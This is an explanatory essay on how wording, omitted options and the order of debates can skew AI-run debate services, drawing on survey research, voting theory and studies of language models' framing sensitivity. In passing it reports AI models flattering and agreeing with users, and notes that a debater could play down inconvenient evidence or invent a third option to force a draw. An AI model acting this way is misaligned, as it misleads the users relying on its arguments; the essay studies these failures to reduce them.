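This protection is incomplete because the competing-frames experiments gave each side its own frame. In an AI debate, both sides argue about the same proposition, and when the sides are assigned, neither side wrote it.

Wording is easiest to correct when it describes an outcome inside a debater's argument. If one debater reports that 30% of the centre's shops expect to lose customers under a ban, the other can point out that 70% do not. Druckman did much the same in his restatement condition, which usually corrected the effect of the wording.

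Emphasis in the proposition is harder to offset. "The city should give its centre back to pedestrians" implies that cars have taken the streets from them. The debater in favour can rely on this frame without arguing for it and use all its space for further arguments. Its opponent must either use some of its own space to dispute "give back" or let the phrase stand, and in both cases the phrase stays at the top of the page. The debate would then favour the proposition even if the two sides' arguments were balanced. But Chong and Druckman found that a frame's strength matters more than how often people see it, so a good reply could outweigh a slanted phrase however prominently the service displays it.

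A second debater is likely to help least when the question-setter is choosing between "ban" and "allow". Suppose a resident reads both cases and concludes that cars are a nuisance but a ban is too harsh. The resident answers no when asked whether the city should ban cars from its centre, but may also answer no when asked whether it should allow them, out of reluctance to endorse the traffic. The same opinion then counts in favour of cars under the first wording and against them under the second. If many users are undecided in this way, the question-setter's choice of verb could determine which side wins the vote.

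The debater arguing for the ban could describe it more gently, perhaps as "keeping the centre free of cars", which might reduce the effect of the wording. But the user still has to vote on the original sentence.

The competing-frames research cannot show how much of the wording effect would remain after people hear both sides. Chong and Druckman varied the arguments people read but asked everyone the same final question, while Rugg and the Utrecht team varied the question without supplying a debate. An experiment could separate the effects of wording and arguments by varying the proposition and having some people read the debate while others read no arguments. If the gap between "ban" and "allow" is smaller among those who read the debate, the arguments do reduce the effect of the wording.

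Such an experiment should also ask people what they want to happen to the streets, because wording may change an answer without changing the opinion behind it. A resident who says no to both versions may have a stable view that neither version captures. This would matter little to someone who reads a debate for its arguments, but it would matter more on a service that publishes vote totals, because anyone who saw only the totals would take them as a judgment about cars.

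## Do the AI systems change their own answers with the wording?

A debate service can use one AI model to write the proposition, two more to argue about it and another to summarise who won, and the wording might matter at each step. The model that writes the proposition may pick up a slant from what the user typed. Debaters argue more persuasively for a side they already favour, so a wording that changes which side they favour also changes which side is argued better. The summariser may then judge the arguments against the same slanted proposition.

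Models do change their stance when the wording changes, so the study of debaters' own beliefs had to drop about half of its questions.

### Should he rob the store?

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put 14 moral dilemmas to 16 models. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models read the story and one proposal, then had to answer "agree" or "disagree" before giving their reasons. Each proposal came in four wordings, which for this story were roughly:

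- They should rob the store.
- They should not rob the store.
- They should save their daughter even if it means robbing the store.
- They should not save their daughter if it means robbing the store.

Each model answered every version 30 times, for about 27,000 answers in total. Elkins and Chun then scored each answer by whether it endorsed the action. Agreeing that he should rob the store counted as endorsing the robbery, and so did disagreeing that he should not. A model with a settled view of the robbery should therefore endorse it equally often under both wordings.

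The table shows how often each group of models endorsed the action, averaged over all the dilemmas. The small open-weight models are four systems that anyone can download, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

| Wording | Small open-weight models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
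| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, so they rejected about three-quarters of the proposals with either wording. The 77% therefore does not mean that they made a case for robbery. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar bias in older models, which tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

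The commercial models changed their answers less on average, but they shifted a lot on some dilemmas. US models endorsed the robbery 40% of the time under "should" and 98% under "should not". In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. Adding "not" raised endorsement from 50% to 88% among US models and lowered it from 48% to 25% among Chinese ones. To exploit the wording, whoever sets the question would need to know which model will answer it.

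Negation also made the models disagree with each other more. Two models gave the same verdict 73% of the time under "should" and 59% under "should not". On a service like AI Roundtable, where models discuss a question only if their first votes differ, the wording could determine whether they discuss it at all.

### The Negation Sensitivity Index

Elkins and Chun summarise each model's instability in one number, the Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI):

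NSI = highest endorsement rate across the wordings − lowest endorsement rate across the wordings

A score of 0 means the wording made no difference, and a score of 1 means it completely reversed the verdict. From the table, the small models as a group scored 0.76 (1.00 − 0.24). Individual models ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for two of the small ones. Price and size predicted the scores imperfectly, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, scored 0.71. Reasoning before answering seemed to reduce the effect of wording. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without it and 0.20 with it.

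The index probably exaggerates the problem. It compares the highest and lowest rates across four wordings, and the two longer wordings do more than add or remove a "not". A model may reject "They should not save their daughter if it means robbing the store" simply because the daughter would die. Random variation also raises the score, because the highest and lowest of four noisy rates will differ even for a stable model. Correcting for this variation lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.18 to 0.07.

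A bigger problem is the agree/disagree scoring. Two trained annotators read 198 of the answers in full. The scoring had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but 39 (38%) did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those 39 the model's reasoning opposed it. Using the annotators' labels, Elkins and Chun estimate genuine endorsement across all the models at 34% under "should", 26% under "should not" and 42% under the longer negative wording. These estimates come from a small sample, but they suggest much of the large swing in the small models came from forcing a one-word verdict.

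Rejecting "should not" also doesn't imply endorsing "should", because someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can consistently reject both. The annotators found only one answer of this kind. In another 23, the model was uncertain or refused to judge, but the format still required it to pick a side.

For a debate, the most useful part of the paper may be a simpler check, which adds the share of answers that agree with "should" to the share that agree with "should not". The total should be 1 if the model always takes a side and the wording has no effect. It was about 0.9 for the US models, 1.2 for the Chinese ones and just under 0.5 for the small ones. Unlike the NSI, this total shows the direction of the problem. If it is below 1, the model sometimes rejects both sentences, which can be reasonable, but if it is above 1, the model sometimes agrees with both, which is never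 reasonable.

### Results on newer models

The commercial models in that study included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, all of which now have newer versions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models, including the later Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Huang asked them whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it, and varied which answer was listed first. The models gave 1.35 million answers across 20 moral dilemmas.

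The form of the question biased every model, but in different ways. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored 0.91, because it strongly favoured the word "no" and, to a lesser extent, whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unaffected on this test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It leaned towards approval when asked "Do you approve?" and towards opposition when asked "Do you oppose?" A company that only flipped the question and compared the yes/no answers would have missed this bias.

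Reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not reliably remove them. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning did well on every measure. Huang also found that the wording mattered most on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and hardly at all where it had a firm view. This is a problem for debates, because people mostly want them on questions that could go either way.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 systems, up to GPT-6.1 Sol, about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. It put every question once for each option. Telling the model "I've settled on Luna" before asking if Luna was the better choice raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

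Answers to the supposedly neutral questions differed too. Models said yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the question included both names, and 71% to "Should I go with Luna?" A model can find either name good enough, so it can say yes to the "should" question for each. Similarly, it might say that the city should ban cars and, when asked separately, that the city should charge drivers instead.

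Ordinary rephrasing seems to affect answers less. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios in two equivalent versions. Each model reached the same verdict on both versions for nine or all ten scenarios. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and none tested a reversal from "should" to "should not".

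The problem extends beyond moral questions. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on cases from law, finance and medicine that experts had already answered. The models got 55% to 62% of multiple-choice questions right when the wording was neutral, 70% to 90% when it pointed to the correct answer, and 48% to 62% when it pointed to a wrong one. No model answered every yes/no version of any case correctly, though this is a harsh standard because each case had more than 50 versions. The largest model had 70 billion parameters and none could reason before answering, so the best current systems would probably do better.

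All of these studies recorded a model's answer before it received any opposing argument. They show that wording can affect a debater's or summariser's starting position, but not how much of that effect would remain after a debate.

### Can a service reduce the effect?

One option is to reword the user's input before it reaches the models. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) turned each of 40 debatable questions into statements of varying confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flattered and agreed with the user much more when given a statement than when given a question. Having a separate model first rewrite the statement as a question reduced this more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic.

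A debate service could easily do the same. If a resident types "I'm convinced that cars are ruining the centre", a model could rewrite the message so that the debaters don't see the conviction. But that model would then be setting the question, having read the original message.

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had models consider the opposite wording of a question, write themselves guidelines on fairness, and then revise their first answer. On a test about social stereotypes, the gap in bias between positive and negative wordings shrank by 92% on average across eight small open-weight models. The right answer on that test was always "unknown", so a model could become more consistent by declining to choose. A debater with an assigned side cannot decline, and the method might help less with questions where both answers are defensible.

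Elkins and Chun recommend asking a model the question in both wordings and flagging any contradiction before a user sees the answer, but they have not tested whether this helps. Huang has stronger evidence for letting models state their decision in their own words instead of in one word. A second model then classified each answer, and 97.5% of the answers contained a clear decision. Two classifying models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions. A service that publishes the models' own votes could collect them this way with little extra work.

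The summary of the debate needs separate care. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examines how a model can change a text's framing when summarising it, which could bias the reader. A summariser that fails to recognise uncertainty may also name a winner when the debate was inconclusive. When Elkins and Chun tried replacing their annotators with GPT-4o mini, it recognised support and opposition almost as well as people did, but it never labelled an answer as uncertain or as a refusal. A newer model, GPT-5 mini, did worse and sorted every answer into just two categories.

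Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models accepted a counterargument more readily when it came as a user's reply than when they compared both arguments side by side, so it seems better to give the summariser both cases at once. If a user objects to a summary and the summariser reverses it, the reversal does not prove that the user was right.

### A polarity-pair test for a debate

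A company could use the same method to find out whether its wording affects its users. In an invented example, two hundred people read the same arguments about cars in the city centre. A random half then judge the proposition "The city should ban cars from its centre", and 58% agree. The other half judge "The city should not ban cars from its centre", and 54% agree.

Support for the ban is 58% by the first result and 100% − 54% = 46% by the second. The gap of 12 percentage points is the estimated effect of the wording, and here it changes which side wins. Since 58% and 54% add up to 112%, at least 12% would have agreed with both sentences if everyone had judged both at these rates. People who think a ban is permissible but not required cannot account for this overlap, because they would reject both sentences.

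With 100 people in each group, though, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time even if the wording had no effect. The company would need roughly 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points. It would also need to test several topics, because users with firm opinions may not react to the wording, and one lopsided debate could make a bad format look safe.

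The test would miss any effect of the wording on the debaters, because everyone reads the same arguments. In a real service, the AIs might argue differently about "should not ban". To measure this, the company could generate one debate under each wording and split the users who read each debate into two groups, one judging each sentence. Comparing the four groups would separate the wording's effect on the arguments from its effect on the final vote. Several debates per wording would be better, since two debates can differ by chance.

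A slant that both sentences share would also go unnoticed. Adding "not" to "The city should give its centre back to pedestrians" leaves the loaded phrase in place, so the pair might produce no gap. Neither version of the ban proposition would show how many users prefer a charge. Opposite effects can also cancel each other out if some users tend to agree with whatever they read and others tend to reject it.

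A model could pass the test and still give a bad verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of the most ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But on a separate test that told the same conflict from each person's point of view, the model sided with whoever was telling the story in 44% of cases, almost exactly as often as before training.

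## What happens when the best answer is not one of the two?

Better wording cannot help a resident who would rather charge drivers than ban cars, because the charge is missing from the answers.

Logicians often describe a question as a way of dividing up the possibilities. In *Questions as cognitive filters*, Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2025) give the example of four possible states of the world, in two of which John killed Alan. The question "Did John kill Alan?" partitions the four into a "yes" group and a "no" group, meaning that each state falls into exactly one group. States in the same group can still be very different. Alan may have died of a heart attack in one "no" state and been killed by someone else in the other, but both count as "no".

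The two sides of a debate often fail to form a partition, because they leave some possibilities out or because they overlap.

### Can both sides be wrong, or both be right?

A reader can classify a pair of sides by asking only whether both could be right and whether both could be wrong. The examples in the table are about an imaginary museum.

| Relation | Example | Could both be right? | Could both be wrong? |
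|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictories | "The museum opened before 1950" and "The museum did not open before 1950" | No | No |
| Contraries | "The museum opened in 1948" and "The museum opened in 1952" | No | Yes |
| Overlapping sides | "The museum needs a new roof" and "The museum needs more staff" | Yes | Yes |

Ruling out one side settles the matter only when exactly one of the two must be true. Sometimes both can be true. For example, a leak shows that a museum needs a roof, but has no bearing on whether it needs staff. An AI assigned to argue for staff would still have a reason to play down the leak, because the AI wins only if the user prefers its side.

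All three pairs look the same on a screen, with one AI on each side. Policy claims are especially easy to misclassify. "The city should ban cars" and "The city should not ban cars" are contradictories if the second means only that the city has no duty to ban them. If it means a ban would be wrong, they are contraries, because both are false if the city is free to do either.

A 2008 Pew poll offered overlapping sides when it asked Americans whether protecting the environment or developing new sources of energy should be the more important priority. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, objected in a blog post, *The Problem with the Pew Poll* (2008), that a country can do both. It suggested that a choice between clean and dirty energy would have produced very different results. EDF had an interest in explaining away a poll that seemed to favour drilling, and the question is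 defensible, since a government with limited money may have to rank two good aims. An AI debate on the same question would be harder to defend, because each AI would have to argue against a goal that its own side could accept, and a user might conclude that new energy always comes at the environment's expense.

### What does "no" commit its defender to?

The AI arguing against a ban may have to defend either the present streets or anything except a ban. Survey research suggests that naming the alternative can change people's answers. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that people give much the same answers to "Do you favour X?" and "Do you favour or oppose X?". Experiments have often, though not always, found large differences when the question becomes "Do you favour X or Y?". Naming Y can bring in new issues, so people are no longer making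 the same choice.

The choice of the second side can change the result. Suppose that of 100 residents, 40 want a ban most, 35 want a charge, and 25 want no change. Of the 35 who want a charge, 25 prefer a ban to no change. If "no" means anything except a ban, the ban loses by 60 to 40. If the second side is instead "leave the streets as they are", the same residents with the same preferences favor the ban by 65 to 35.

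The meaning of "no" also affects the arguments. If it means anything except a ban, the AI defending it can propose a charge when its opponent describes the traffic, and better buses when its opponent says a charge would be unfair to poorer drivers. This switching breaks no rule, whereas Alice in the vacation example would lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii. If "no" means keeping the streets as they are, the AI has to defend the existing traffic jams too.

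A service could make the "no" side name its alternative in its opening statement. The user would then know what the ban is being compared with, but neither side would argue for any other alternative.

### Three possible causes of a fish die-off

When both sides can be wrong, a user may learn something true from a debate and still reach a badly mistaken conclusion. Suppose thousands of fish have died in a river from exactly one of three causes. Before hearing any evidence, a well-informed person gives pesticide (A) a probability of 0.2, disease (B) 0.2, and low oxygen (C) 0.6. A service then stages a debate over whether pesticide or disease killed the fish.

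The main evidence is that the fish died the day after heavy rain. The probability of that timing would be 0.8 if pesticide killed them, 0.2 if disease did and 0.5 if low oxygen did. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each cause by multiplying its starting probability by the probability of the timing given that cause, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

| Cause | Before | Chance of this timing | Product | After | After, if the user forgets C |
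|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pesticide | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| B: disease | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| C: low oxygen | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | – |

A user who forgets that low oxygen is also a possible cause ends up 80% sure that pesticide killed the fish, when the correct figure is 32%. This can happen without either debater saying anything false. The user is right that pesticide is four times as likely as disease, but that comparison leaves out the chance that low oxygen killed the fish.

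The correct figure follows from the mistaken one:

P(A) = P(A, if the cause is A or B) × (1 − P(C)) = 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32

The harm therefore depends on how likely the excluded options are given the evidence. If the final probability of low oxygen had been 0.10, the correct probability for pesticide would have been 0.72, and forgetting low oxygen would have mattered much less.

More evidence may not help. Suppose the river was also unusually warm that week, and this is five times as likely if the cause was low oxygen as if it was pesticide or disease. Low oxygen should then rise to 0.88, and pesticide should fall to 0.09. A user who has forgotten low oxygen stays at 0.80 for pesticide, because the warmth is equally likely under pesticide and disease. For the same reason, neither debater gains by mentioning it. Conradie and colleagues assume in their model that a person's question filters out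 information that doesn't bear on it. They did not test this on people, but it describes the user's mistake well.

### Do people look beyond the answers on offer?

In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested how far a list of answers confines people. They asked one group of Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and only about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. Another group heard a question that listed those four problems and invited people to name a different one if they preferred, and 60% picked one of the four. Schaeffer and Presser (2003) mention in *The Science of Asking Questions* that, in Schuman and Scott's work, many people also chose the invention of the computer as an important social change when they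 saw it on a list, but few thought of it unprompted.

Schuman and Presser had earlier asked what people most wanted in a job, in an experiment that Kalton and Schuman review. One group chose from five answers, such as high income and chances for advancement, and all but 1% picked one of the five. When another group answered in their own words, nearly 60% of the answers fell outside the list. Of the people who saw the list, 59% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, but only 21% of those who answered in their own words said something comparable. Schuman and Presser then rebuilt the list from people's own answers, but the new list still covered only 58% of the answers to the open question.

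Answers chosen from a list may still be sincere, because people can fail to think of something and then recognise it as exactly what they believe. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that well-made lists sometimes classify people more accurately than open questions do. Schuman (2008), in *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys*, argues that open and closed questions can both constrain answers and recommends using them together to build better lists. A debate service could follow this advice by asking people an open question first and choosing the two sides from their answers.

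The results are discouraging for an excluded option, though. If people recognise good answers more easily than they think of them, many users who would support a charge if they saw it listed will not think of it during a debate about a ban. Debate users have more time than survey respondents, and a debater may mention the charge, but reading a long exchange about two answers could also make users less likely to think of a third.

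### Do AI models reject a list of wrong answers?

An AI that judges or summarises a debate must also recognise when neither side is right. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested nine models on 1,118 mathematics questions, each with up to ten answers. They removed the correct answer from each question and told the models to abstain if no listed answer was valid. The stated scoring deducted a point for a wrong choice and nothing for abstaining.

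Every model still chose wrong answers. GPT-5 had answered 98.3% of the original questions correctly, but it picked one of the remaining wrong answers 11.6% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 96.7% and 20.7%. The weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, chose a wrong answer 52.2% of the time. Not knowing the correct answer explains only a little of this, because on the questions that each model had previously got right in every run, GPT-5 still chose a wrong answer 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time.

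When the prompt explained only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose wrong answers to 31.2% of the questions it could solve. The rate fell to 9.1% when the prompt also told it to abstain if no option was valid. An instruction about uncertainty did not help this model. Kim and Jung also varied the size of the penalty for six models, which had little effect on any of them. A company that wants an AI judge to recognise a bad pair of sides should therefore tell it plainly that both may be wrong.

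Mathematics may also be the easy case. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong answer 14.4% of the time on the mathematics questions and 46.5% of the time on 340 questions from a range of subjects. The two sets differ in other ways, including the number of options, so subject matter may not explain the whole gap. Newer models may do better on both, but no calculation would show a model that every option in a question about traffic policy is wrong.

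Models can make this mistake even after reasoning correctly. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reports that two open-weight models failed to choose "none of the above" or "something else" when they should have in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's. They kept recalculating to match one of the listed numbers. A summariser with this habit might declare a winner in an inconclusive debate. Written reasons offer some protection, as GPT-5.4's objection on AI Roundtable showed.

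### Why keep to two sides?

A debate is easier to follow with two sides, because each argument gets a direct reply and the user always knows which position a criticism is aimed at. With three positions there are three pairs to compare, and with six there are fifteen. If each debater writes 600 words, a debate between two takes about five minutes to read and a debate between six takes about fifteen.

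Some decisions have only two possible answers by the time a user faces them. If the council has already drafted a by-law and will vote on it next week, a debate on whether to pass it covers every option the council still has.

The fish debate still gave the user the correct likelihood of pesticide relative to disease. The company could make the limits of that comparison clear by titling the debate "If the cause was either pesticide or disease, which is more likely?" This would cost the company nothing, but users might forget the "if" by the end.

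### A "neither" verdict and a list of omitted answers

A company could keep two debaters and let the user vote for neither. Survey results suggest that the service would have to display this option rather than wait for users to volunteer it. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments that asked people about proposed laws hardly anyone had heard of. When the question did not mention having no opinion, 30% of people gave an opinion, compared with 10% or less when it did. On other topics, first asking people whether they had an opinion typically raised the share who said they had none by 20 to 25 percentage points.

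Offering a middle answer raised the share of people taking a neutral view by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. In the first series, both sides lost support in proportion, so the balance between them stayed the same. In the second, the balance shifted in two of the three experiments that used three-point scales. Adding a "neither" button could therefore change which side is ahead, as well as how many people support either side.

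Users should be able to choose "neither is right" separately from "I can't tell" and, where the sides overlap, from "both are right". Someone who gives a third answer, such as low oxygen, a probability of 0.60 has a definite view, and a single button for all undecided users would hide it.

Allowing a verdict of "neither" would also change the debaters' incentives, since it would presumably count as a draw. The AI defending disease is losing, so it would benefit from a draw and could get one by bringing up low oxygen. But a debater losing to a correct opponent would have the same incentive, and might invent a third possibility.

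A "neither" button does little for users who never think of another answer. Schuman and Scott's respondents could name a different problem, but most still chose from the list. Showing the omitted answers by name should help more. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) describes an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which car mechanics estimated why a car would not start. The mechanics put the chance of a cause other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine at 22%. When the list split these other causes into specific ones, such as the starting system, their total rose to 44%. The mechanics had 15 years of experience on average and must have known about those causes, but they gave them less weight when the list did not name them.

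A line under the fish debate could therefore read "Not debated: low oxygen in the water". Naming a cause may make it seem more likely to the user, which makes such a list useful but could also make it misleading if the cause is far-fetched. Whoever writes the list would need to judge which omitted answers are serious, and the user would see no arguments for or against them.

A third debater could supply those arguments. In the fish example, this would solve the problem completely, because there are only three causes. In the traffic example, even with a debater for the charge, no one would argue for better buses, and the user would have 50% more to read.

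Users can also add answers that the question-setter missed. *Wiki surveys* describes a project with the New York City Mayor's Office that started with 25 ideas for a greener city. Visitors chose between two ideas at a time, could answer "I can't decide", and could submit their own ideas for the office to approve. Over about four months, 1,436 people submitted 464 new ideas, and 8 of the 10 highest-scoring ideas came from participants. The other 2 came from the original 25, so the typical submission was probably no better than the office's own ideas, but the office would have missed most of the best ideas if it had used only its own list. A debate service could collect suggestions in the same way and use them to choose its next pair of sides, although this wouldn't help the first readers.

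### Giving a settled matter two sides

A question-setter can also distort a debate by including an answer that the evidence has already ruled out. Suppose laboratories find lethal amounts of pesticide in nearly all the dead fish, and scientists become 98% sure that pesticide killed them. A debate over whether the cause was pesticide or disease would still give each AI half the space, and a user who knew nothing else could reasonably conclude that scientists were divided. The AI arguing for disease would also need sources, and if the service had to take them from unreliable sites, as in the COVID-19 experiment, half the debate would rest on bad sources.

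Refusing to hold the debate has drawbacks too, since the debates in that experiment made people more accurate about claims that experts had already checked. People who doubt a settled claim may learn more from hearing the best case against their view than from being told the claim is settled.

A service could hold the debate and state above it how much of the evidence supports each side. It could also change the debate to a question that is still open, such as whether the city should restrict pesticide use near the river. In both cases, somebody must first decide that the original question is settled. If they are wrong, the correct answer is excluded, and a new debate about pesticide rules would give users little reason to look for it.

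## Can the choice of pairs decide a question with many sides?

A service could avoid excluding the charge by holding a series of two-sided debates, with the winner of the first facing the remaining answer. The order of the debates can determine which answer wins, even though every answer would get a turn.

### Three policies that beat each other in a circle

The three policies for the city centre are to ban cars (B), charge drivers (C) or make no change (N). Suppose the residents fall into three groups of equal size.

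| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | N |
| 2 | C | N | B |
| 3 | N | B | C |

The ban beats the charge because groups 1 and 3 prefer it. The charge beats no change because groups 1 and 2 prefer it. Yet no change beats the ban because groups 2 and 3 prefer it. Each policy beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

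| First debate | Winner | Second debate | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against N | N |
| C against N | C | C against B | B |
| N against B | N | N against C | C |

The policy that enters last always wins. A question-setter who wants the streets left alone only has to save "no change" for the second debate. The result depends on the schedule even if both debates are fair and every resident votes honestly.

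Cycles arise only with certain mixes of opinion. In the earlier example, 40 of the hundred residents most want a ban, 35 a charge and 25 no change. If the residents who most want a ban or no change all put the charge second, the charge beats the ban by 60 to 40 and no change by 75 to 25. It then wins any series that includes it, so the question-setter can stop it only by leaving it out.

### Can a series of debates lead one user in a circle?

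A resident who ranks the charge first, the ban second and no change third will pick the charge as soon as it appears and stay with it. For users with a consistent ranking, the order of the debates makes no difference unless they forget the earlier arguments, and the harm comes from leaving an option out of the debates.

Many people read a debate because they have no ranking yet. Suppose a resident cares about three things:

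- **Air quality.** The ban is best, then the charge, then no change.
- **The city's budget.** The charge brings in money, no change costs nothing, and the ban loses parking fees.
- **Fairness to poorer drivers.** No change lets everyone drive, the ban stops everyone alike, and the charge stops only those who cannot pay.

If the resident always chooses the policy that does better on two of the three criteria, the criteria act like the three groups of voters, and the last policy to appear wins. A resident who instead scores each policy on each criterion and adds up the scores cannot have preferences that form a circle, because the totals have a single order. The circle arises from counting criteria without considering how much each one matters. Debates may encourage this, since each debater gains by dwelling on the criteria that favour its side.

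A service could check for a cycle by asking the user to compare the final winner with the policy that lost the first debate. In the first row of the table, the user would compare no change with the charge. A user who then chooses the charge has not reached a settled view.

### How much power does control of the agenda give?

Real policies usually differ in more than one respect. A city that restricts cars has to decide how large to make the restricted zone and how much to charge drivers to enter it. Economists picture each policy as a point on a graph, with the size of the zone on one axis and the price on the other. Each resident has an ideal point and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point.

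If residents disagree only about the size of the zone, the size that the median resident wants beats every other in a majority vote. When two or more things are in dispute, usually no policy beats all the others. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that in that case some chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other.

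In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. Under these conditions, a series of two-way votes can end at a policy that everybody likes less than another available one. For example, the three groups might also consider a fourth policy, K, which is the same charge except that drivers have to queue at a kiosk to pay it. Everyone ranks K directly below C. The charge loses to the ban, the ban loses to no change, and no change then loses to K, because groups 1 and 2 prefer any charge to none. The residents end up with the kiosk although they would all rather pay automatically.

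To use this power, the question-setter must know what the voters want and be able to hold as many votes as the chain needs. The voters must also pick whichever of the two options they prefer, without thinking about the next vote. Voters who look ahead can change the result. When the first debate is between the ban and the charge, group 1 can foresee that the ban would then lose to no change, which is group 1's last choice. If group 1 votes for the charge instead, the charge wins both rounds.

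*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 article, reports that many theorists had argued that strategic voting of this kind greatly reduces the agenda-setter's power. It objects that they had considered only one type of agenda, and that the setter keeps more influence under other types that legislatures commonly use. In the three-policy cycle, the setter loses no power when everyone looks ahead, because each of the three orders still produces a different winner. The setter only has to pick a different order. Users of a debate service will probably vote sincerely anyway, since they are trying to form an opinion rather than pass a bill.

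Feld, Grofman and Miller found a more important restriction in *Limits on Agenda Control*. Moving a series of votes towards the centre of the voters' ideal points is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. A company that ran two or three debates on traffic could therefore shift the result from one moderate policy to another more easily than it could bring its users to an extreme one.

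### The flying club

Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, used an agenda to try to steer a real group's decision. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to make its final choice of a new aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those that remained. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed a sequence of votes to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

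A single club meeting is weak evidence, because the members might have picked that fleet anyway. The two researchers also ran several series of experiments and concluded that, within some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know how wide that range was.

A group facing hundreds of options has to narrow them down in stages, and so would a debate service with a broad question. It might follow what seems the natural order, with a first debate on whether the city should restrict cars at all and a second on whether to use a ban or a charge. Group 2, whose favourite is the charge, would probably vote for restrictions in the first debate and help them win. The ban would then beat the charge in the second, leaving group 2 with the policy it likes least. Its members would have done better to vote against restrictions, but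 they could not have told that from the first question alone.

### A proposal to take or leave

Someone who controls the agenda may need only one round of voting to influence the outcome. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed an official who puts a single spending proposal to the voters. If a majority rejects it, the status quo stays in place. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters prefer.

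Suppose a resident would like the city to close ten streets to cars, and dislikes each street too many as much as each street too few. The city has closed four so far. A proposal to close 16 is six streets above the resident's ideal, and the status quo is six below it, so the resident would just about accept 16. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.) If the city has closed none, the resident would accept as many as 20. If it has already closed eight, the limit is 12. The general formula for this resident is

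largest acceptable number = 2 × ideal number − present number

as long as the present number is below the ideal. A worse status quo thus allows a more extreme proposal. If anyone could put forward a rival plan, somebody would suggest ten streets, and ten would beat 16.

The same thing happens with many voters, except that the official needs to satisfy only a majority. Romer and Rosenthal give an example with three voters and a worn-out bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the highway department can get approved, even though the old bridge's condition shouldn't affect how large the new one needs to be. The voter whose support the department needs also changes with the old bridge's condition, and is not always the one with the middle preference.

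Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model on school budgets in Oregon, where districts needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit based on their 1916 spending. The model predicts that, other things being equal, a district with a low limit will spend more than one with a high limit, because its voters have more to fear from a rejected budget. They were still developing the test when they published.

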